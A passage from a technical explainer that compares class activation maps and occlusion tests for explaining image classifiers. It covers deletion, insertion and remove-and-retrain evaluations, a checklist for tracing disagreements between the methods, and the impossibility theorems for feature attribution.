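| HiResCAM | 1, 3, 2 | 1.4, 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.0, 1.5 | 1.25 |

Occlusion and Grad-CAM tie on both the deletion and insertion tests, even though one ranks region 3 first and the other ranks it last. HiResCAM does worst on deletion and best on insertion. A ranking scores well on deletion if removing regions in that order destroys the prediction quickly, and on insertion if adding them in that order builds it quickly. In a network with redundancy, the same order might not do both.

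The same reversal occurs on real photographs. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) ran the deletion and insertion tests on 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network, using black as the fill and the class probability as the output. RISE was the method in their comparison most similar to the sliding patch. On a ResNet-50, it did better than Grad-CAM at deletion, where lower is better, with an average probability of 0.125 against 0.139. Grad-CAM did better at insertion, where higher is better, with 0.563 against 0.480.

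Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score of the established methods, 0.065, and the worst insertion score, 0.154, probably because its highest-ranked pixels are scattered. Blacking out scattered pixels can damage the texture of the whole image, but revealing them on a black background does not produce a recognisable object. If so, the deletion score partly measures how the network reacts to black dots.

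The test therefore depends on the fill, as occlusion does. Blücher and colleagues measured this dependence, and it may have favoured one of the maps in the flood study.

Which method scores best can also depend on the metric. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), Score-CAM overlapped best with the outlines of birds, but its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.426, about 2.6 times that of the paper's own method. A map that covers the whole bird scores well on overlap, while one that picks out a few decisive details does better on deletion.

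The scale of the test also affects the scores. When *NObSP* (2026) measured faithfulness pixel by pixel, every class activation method scored near zero. The paper attributes this to the coarseness of the maps and evaluates them over larger regions instead. A pixel-level test would penalise Grad-CAM for lacking detail that its grid is too coarse to show.

Deletion tests are still useful for detecting a map that contains no information about the network. All four methods that Kanamugire and Djoumessi tested beat a random order, including Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, which disagreed with each other. Maps that rank features differently can therefore pass the same test.

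### The same output by a different route

Deletion and insertion tests measure only the output, so they cannot show whether a partly covered image produces it in the same way as the original. Zhang and McMillan demonstrated this by building a method that optimises the insertion score directly. It adjusts a nested series of masks, each revealing more of the image, to maximise the class score at every stage.

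The researchers switched off channels near the end of the network one at a time to find out which internal features the original prediction depended on. At each step they chose the channel whose removal lowered the class probability most, and they stopped once that probability had fallen by half. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. If a map's high score depended on the original features, most of that score should disappear.

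| Method | VGG-16: insertion score | VGG-16: share that survives | ResNet-50: insertion score | ResNet-50: share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 39% | 0.563 | 43% |
| RISE | 0.431 | 36% | 0.480 | 38% |
| Direct optimisation | 0.729 | 79% | 0.849 | 82% |

Direct optimisation had by far the highest insertion scores, and about four fifths of each score remained after the chosen channels were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels left the scores almost unchanged for every method, so the losses in the table depended on which channels were switched off. The optimised masks produced the same class mainly through other features, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. Even when it started from an entirely black image, the optimisation produced the requested class for 94.7% of targets on VGG-16 and 97.1% on ResNet-50.

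The optimised maps did less well on deletion, where they scored worse than Grad-CAM and RISE on both networks. Zhang and McMillan largely prevented rerouting by blocking any adjustment that would move an activation further from its value for the original image. The strictest version lowered the surviving share to 36% on VGG-16 and 42% on ResNet-50, and its insertion scores of 0.512 and 0.590 were still above Grad-CAM's.

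The experiment is strong evidence that a high insertion score does not guarantee a faithful map, but it does not show that either Grad-CAM or occlusion is more faithful. The surviving shares for Grad-CAM and RISE are close, and neither method searches for masks that exploit the test. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that setting channels to zero can put a network into an unnatural state.

An ordinary occlusion test has the same limitation. When a patch covers one eye of a cat, the output may stay the same because the network now relies on the other eye, and the test does not detect this change.

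## Which questions each method can answer, and how to trace a disagreement to its cause

People consult class activation maps and occlusion tests with many different questions in mind. The table lists seven common ones.

| Question | Class activation map | Occlusion test | Most direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the last layer hold evidence for the class? | Yes, if the channel weights are valid at every position | Only if it covers grid positions instead of pixels | The contribution of each position |
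| Would the output change if this region became that fill? | No | Yes | Occlusion with that fill |
| Is the region necessary for the prediction? | No | Yes, for the fill used | Occlusion with several fills |
| Is the region sufficient alone? | No | No | Covering everything else |
| Which property of the region counts (shape, colour, texture)? | No | Not with an ordinary fill | Changing one property at a time |
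| Could a retrained network manage without it? | No | No | Removing it and retraining |
| Does the feature cause the outcome in the world? | No | No | An experiment or a causal model of the world |

### Necessity and sufficiency

A single occlusion test can more easily show that a feature is unnecessary than that it is necessary. If the network still predicts "cat" after a plain grey patch has replaced the ear, the ear was not necessary for that prediction. If the prediction changes, the patch itself may have added evidence for another class, so it is worth trying other fills. If the fill repaints the ear, as a diffusion model might, an unchanged prediction does not show that the ear was unnecessary, because the image still contains an ear.

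A sufficiency test covers everything except the region. It takes no more runs than an ordinary occlusion test but alters the image far more. On a 7 by 7 grid, covering all but one cell hides 98% of the image, while hiding a quarter was enough to disrupt the predictions of Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50.

Control runs on other regions help show whether a region that scores well alone contains real evidence. For example, a network might give "cat" a probability of 0.40 when shown a single square region on a blank background. If other regions shown the same way average 0.03, the first region probably contains real evidence for "cat". An average of 0.38 would mean that the network is mostly reacting to the isolated square itself.

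Sarpong and Commey describe two measures that apply the same ideas to the top of a ranking. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing the highest-ranked features, and sufficiency is the drop after removing all the others. Suppose the probability of "cat" is 0.90. Covering the top three regions lowers it to 0.30, and covering everything else lowers it to 0.85. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value means the top regions are nearly sufficient.

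### Properties of a region, and causes in the world

Both methods might highlight a stop sign, but neither map would show whether the network relied on the red colour, the eight-sided outline or the lettering. To find out, someone has to change one property and leave the others alone, for example by recolouring the sign blue.

The occlusion formula still works for such an edit, with the blue sign as the fill. If a grey patch lowers the class score by 4 and the blue sign lowers it by 3, colour matters a great deal to this network. The remaining 1 point does not measure the importance of shape, because colour and shape may interact. Schlegel and Hänsch used this kind of fill in their flood study when they shuffled a region's pixels, which changes its pattern but not its values.

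Claims about the world need different evidence. Sarpong and Commey list three statements they found in applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution value, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. They argue that no standard attribution method supports any of these without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

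An occlusion test replaces a region of the input and reruns the network, so any change in the output is an effect of the replacement. The test can therefore support causal claims about the network, but not about the world. For example, covering a hospital's marker on an X-ray may change the network's diagnosis without changing the patient's lungs.

### Whether a retrained network could manage without the region

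An occlusion test measures how the existing network's output changes when a region is hidden. A new network trained without that region might learn to rely on other features. This matters to a hospital that plans to mask the markers on all its X-rays and train a new classifier, because occlusion results from the old classifier may not predict how well the new one will perform.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) devised a test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, replace the highest-ranked share with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall further than after replacing pixels at random.

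Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the original network's drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than a loss of usable information.

Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and ranked those four last. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell early, which made this worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

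On real photographs, rankings from plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. That test did not include Grad-CAM or occlusion. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) includes Grad-CAM in a similar test on small photographs. Grad-CAM and a learned-mask method did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing the paper's maps removed most of the difference.

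That suggests a bias, which Song, Cha and Seo (2023) measured directly in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, yet in 76 of 81 comparisons it lowered retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement. They also removed half of each bird photograph without using any network to choose what to remove. Retrained accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle, presumably because scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels. A smooth class activation map therefore has an advantage over a detailed pixel map, and a fair comparison with occlusion would have to use both methods to rank the same regions.

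Even a fair comparison would not explain the original network, because the test replaces it with a retrained one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that the results better reflect which features are important in the dataset. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't, they may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information.

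The same question applies to a feature with no fixed place in the input. In *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals*, Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They penalised the network for learning anything that overlapped with features doctors already use. When they ruled out heartbeat timing, the network relied on the P wave instead, a small bump before each beat. When they ruled out both, its performance fell almost to chance. No map of the original network could have shown that these two features were nearly all the usable evidence.

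### Claims about a whole dataset

Averaging maps over a dataset makes sense only if each position means the same thing in every input. Heartbeats occur at different times in different recordings, so Beer and colleagues first lined up the class activation maps on the R-peak, the tallest spike of each beat. They then scaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the maps over the test set.

Other data are aligned from the start, such as the tables of connections among 116 brain regions that Leming, Górriz and Suckling (2020) used in *Ensemble Deep Learning on Large, Mixed-Site fMRI Datasets in Autism*. Each cell stands for the same connection in every scan. They averaged maps for whichever class a network had predicted. Their individual networks were right only 57% of the time on average when separating autistic people from others, so many of those maps were for wrong predictions.

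An average map can also provide a single ranking of features for a whole group. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) describes a remove-and-retrain test on brain recordings in which features were removed in the order given by each participant group's average map. That tests a claim about the group, whereas Hooker and colleagues used a separate order for each image.

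Even with perfect alignment, the choice of summary statistic can reverse the order of the regions. Suppose occlusion gives region A an effect of 0.05 in all ten images of a dataset, and region B an effect of 0.9 in one image and 0 in the other nine. Region B has the higher mean effect (0.09 versus 0.05), but region A has the higher median (0.05 versus 0).

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | 0.05 | 0.09 |
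| Images in which the region ranks first | 9 | 1 |
| Mean after dividing each image's values by their maximum | 0.91 | 0.10 |

B leads on the mean because of a single image. The mean is still the right summary for someone who plans to mask one region in every image and wants to know the total effect. Counting the images in which each region leads better shows what the network usually relies on, and A leads in nine of the ten.

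Scaling each image separately puts A far ahead, because an effect of 0.05 becomes 1 in any image where it is the largest. Researchers usually scale class activation maps this way, so the average of the maps resembles the last row of the table and cannot be used to recover the first. They can compute all three summaries from occlusion effects if they keep the original units.

Rao and colleagues used test images that place the relevant photograph in the same quarter of a grid each time, so the maps are aligned. To keep unusual cases visible, they sorted the maps by how well each one located that photograph and averaged them in separate groups, including the best 2% and the worst 2%. Most methods behaved consistently in the middle of the range but quite differently at the two ends, which a single average would have hidden.

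### A four-step protocol

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a short protocol for investigating a disagreement between two attribution methods:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and rank the same kind of feature, such as pixels or larger regions.
2. Compare what each method treats as the absence of a feature, and which baseline it uses.
3. Measure the approximation error of each method against a more thorough run.
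4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps reveal no difference.

The first step catches many false alarms. The third step matters mainly for methods that rely on sampling, such as RISE, because Grad-CAM and a plain sliding patch give the same map every time.

Grad-CAM and occlusion always differ at the second step, because occlusion defines absence by its fill, while Grad-CAM uses gradients and has no fill. Sarpong and Commey hold that a disagreement is informative about the network only to the extent that the methods share such settings. By that standard, no disagreement between these two methods would count as informative. The protocol is a sound warning against overinterpretation, but it does not identify which difference produced the conflicting ranks.

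### A fuller order of checks

To find the cause, it helps to change one setting at a time, starting with those that take the least computation to test, and see whether the two rankings move closer together.

| Check | Result to look for | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the same output for both methods | The rankings now match | One map explained the class score and the other the probability |
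| 2. Use the same layer and resolution, and keep negative values | The rankings match on the last layer's grid but not on the image | Features that respond to pixels elsewhere, a reaction to the patch, enlargement or ReLU |
| 3. Replace Grad-CAM with HiResCAM | The map moves towards the occlusion ranking at that layer | Averaging the gradients |
| 4. Try several fills and patch sizes | The occlusion ranking itself changes | The fill or the patch |
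| 5. Cover two regions together | The joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects | Redundancy if it is larger, or a need for both regions if it is smaller |
| 6. Keep only one region | The output is high, although covering that region did little | Redundancy |

The second check can also reveal programming errors. In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, setting grid positions to zero one at a time must give the same ranking as the class activation map before ReLU, provided both use the class score. If the rankings differ, the code has a mistake. Such a network doesn't need the third check, because Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map.

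The class activation map can reduce the number of region pairs to test in the fifth check. The most likely candidates are regions that rank high on the map but low by occlusion. Five such regions form only 10 pairs, compared with 1,176 for all 49 regions of a 7 by 7 grid. This shortcut can miss a stand-in that the map also ranks low.

The DiFull grids of Rao and colleagues are a good test of these checks because we know that only the top-left photograph can affect the class score. Grad-CAM also highlights the bottom-right photograph, which is of the same class, while occlusion assigns it no importance.

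1. **Same output.** Using the class score for both methods leaves the disagreement in place.
2. **Same layer.** Rao and colleagues also applied occlusion to the last feature maps. It located the top-left photograph slightly less well, since the patches overlapped more of the border, but the disagreement remained. Displaced features are therefore not the cause.
3. **No averaging.** The highlight on the bottom-right photograph disappears with HiResCAM and with LayerCAM, neither of which averages gradients.

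The third check points to averaging, but region 2 of the three-region network, the stand-in for region 1, gives the same results on the first three checks. The remaining checks distinguish the two cases.

| | Bottom-right photograph | Region 2 of the three-region network |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Positive | 0.3 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of covering it alone, whatever the fill | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of covering it after covering its double | 0 | 0.9 |
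| Rise in score from showing it alone | 0 | 0.9 |

Someone who checked only HiResCAM and single-region occlusion would dismiss both as unused, although only the photograph is irrelevant under every condition.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Sarpong and Commey also argue that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable. They cite a theorem that they summarize as showing that no attribution method can have all of a small set of desirable properties. But the original result, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), is that methods with two particular properties can fail to reveal how a network responds to changes in a feature.

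The first property, completeness, means that a method's values add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for a set of baseline inputs. The second, linearity, means that if a model is a sum of one function per feature, the method gives each feature the value it would get if its function were the whole model.

The theorem concerns someone who has only these values and wants to choose between two descriptions of the network's behaviour near the current input, such as "brightening this pixel changes nothing" and "brightening it raises the score". Specificity is the chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all networks that fit the description. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for drawing conclusions from its values,

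specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. The result assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question and that the family of models is rich enough, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

For example, two networks might score an image by the brightness of one region, which is 5 in the image and 0 in the baseline.

| Brightness | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
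|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from network 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score from network 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Every complete method gives the region a value of 2 in both networks, because the score rises from 0 to 2 between the baseline and the image. Brightening the region from 5 to 6 changes only the second network's score, so the value of 2 is not enough to determine whether brightening has an effect. The theorem therefore shows that methods can agree without answering that question, not that they must disagree.

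Bilodeau and colleagues name SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value, and Integrated Gradients as complete and linear. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME fall outside the theorem. They do not classify class activation maps or sliding-patch occlusion, but their definitions settle the matter:

- **Occlusion** is linear but not complete. In the three-region network, its effects account for only 0.6 of the 1.5 points. The theorem therefore does not cover it.
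- **Grad-CAM** is not complete in general, so the theorem does not cover it either. With average pooling and one linear layer, its unscaled values before ReLU do add up to the score minus the bias, but only over grid positions. The layers being explained are then linear, and the theorem does not apply to families of linear models.

Occlusion has the same underlying problem even though the theorem doesn't cover it. The proof uses only models that add up one function per feature, and occlusion effects are complete for those models. Occlusion with a fill of 0 gives 2 for both networks in the table, just as SHAP does. That result correctly measures the effect of changing the brightness to 0, but it can't be used to determine the effect of changing it to 6.

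Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the problem also occurs outside artificial cases. On three sets of small images, all five methods they tested, including gradients and LIME, predicted the network's response to single-pixel changes only about as well as random guessing. On tabular data, the three methods not covered by the theorem sometimes did much better. The image results provide little evidence about larger regions, since they concern one pixel at a time.

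Their remedy is to define the question exactly and then run the network on many altered inputs. They calculate that, if the network's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a 10-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Occlusion with a well-chosen fill is a small version of the same approach. They also note that nobody has proved when existing mask-based methods, including RISE, are reliable.

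*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports another impossibility result for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features instead of single features. This supports the fifth check, because one value per region cannot show the combined effect of two regions.

### Which map is right

Sarpong and Commey say this question is usually ill-posed. In their example, a model's output is the product of two features, each equal to 1. Integrated Gradients gives each feature a value of 1/2 with a baseline of (0, 0), but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 with a baseline of (1, 0). Both answers are correct, because the first explains the effect of changing both features from 0 to 1 and the second explains the effect of changing only the second feature. On this view, dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers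 leave the baseline unstated or present one answer as the only possible one.

The same reasoning applies to many conflicts between class activation maps and occlusion. If the map ranks regions by how much they contribute to the score, and occlusion ranks them by how much the probability falls when each region is covered, neither ranking is better until someone chooses which question to answer.

However, some maps are wrong whichever question is asked. In the grids of Rao and colleagues, no change to the bottom-right photograph can change the class score. The photograph therefore contributes nothing to the score, is not necessary for it and is not sufficient to raise it. A positive value there is an error under all three meanings of importance, and choosing different axioms does not make it correct.

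A Grad-CAM map could be read as showing where the image contains features like those the network uses to identify the class. On that reading, the highlight on the second photograph is reasonable, and it would help someone who wants to find every object of that class. But it does not explain the prediction, which would have been the same with any other photograph in that corner.
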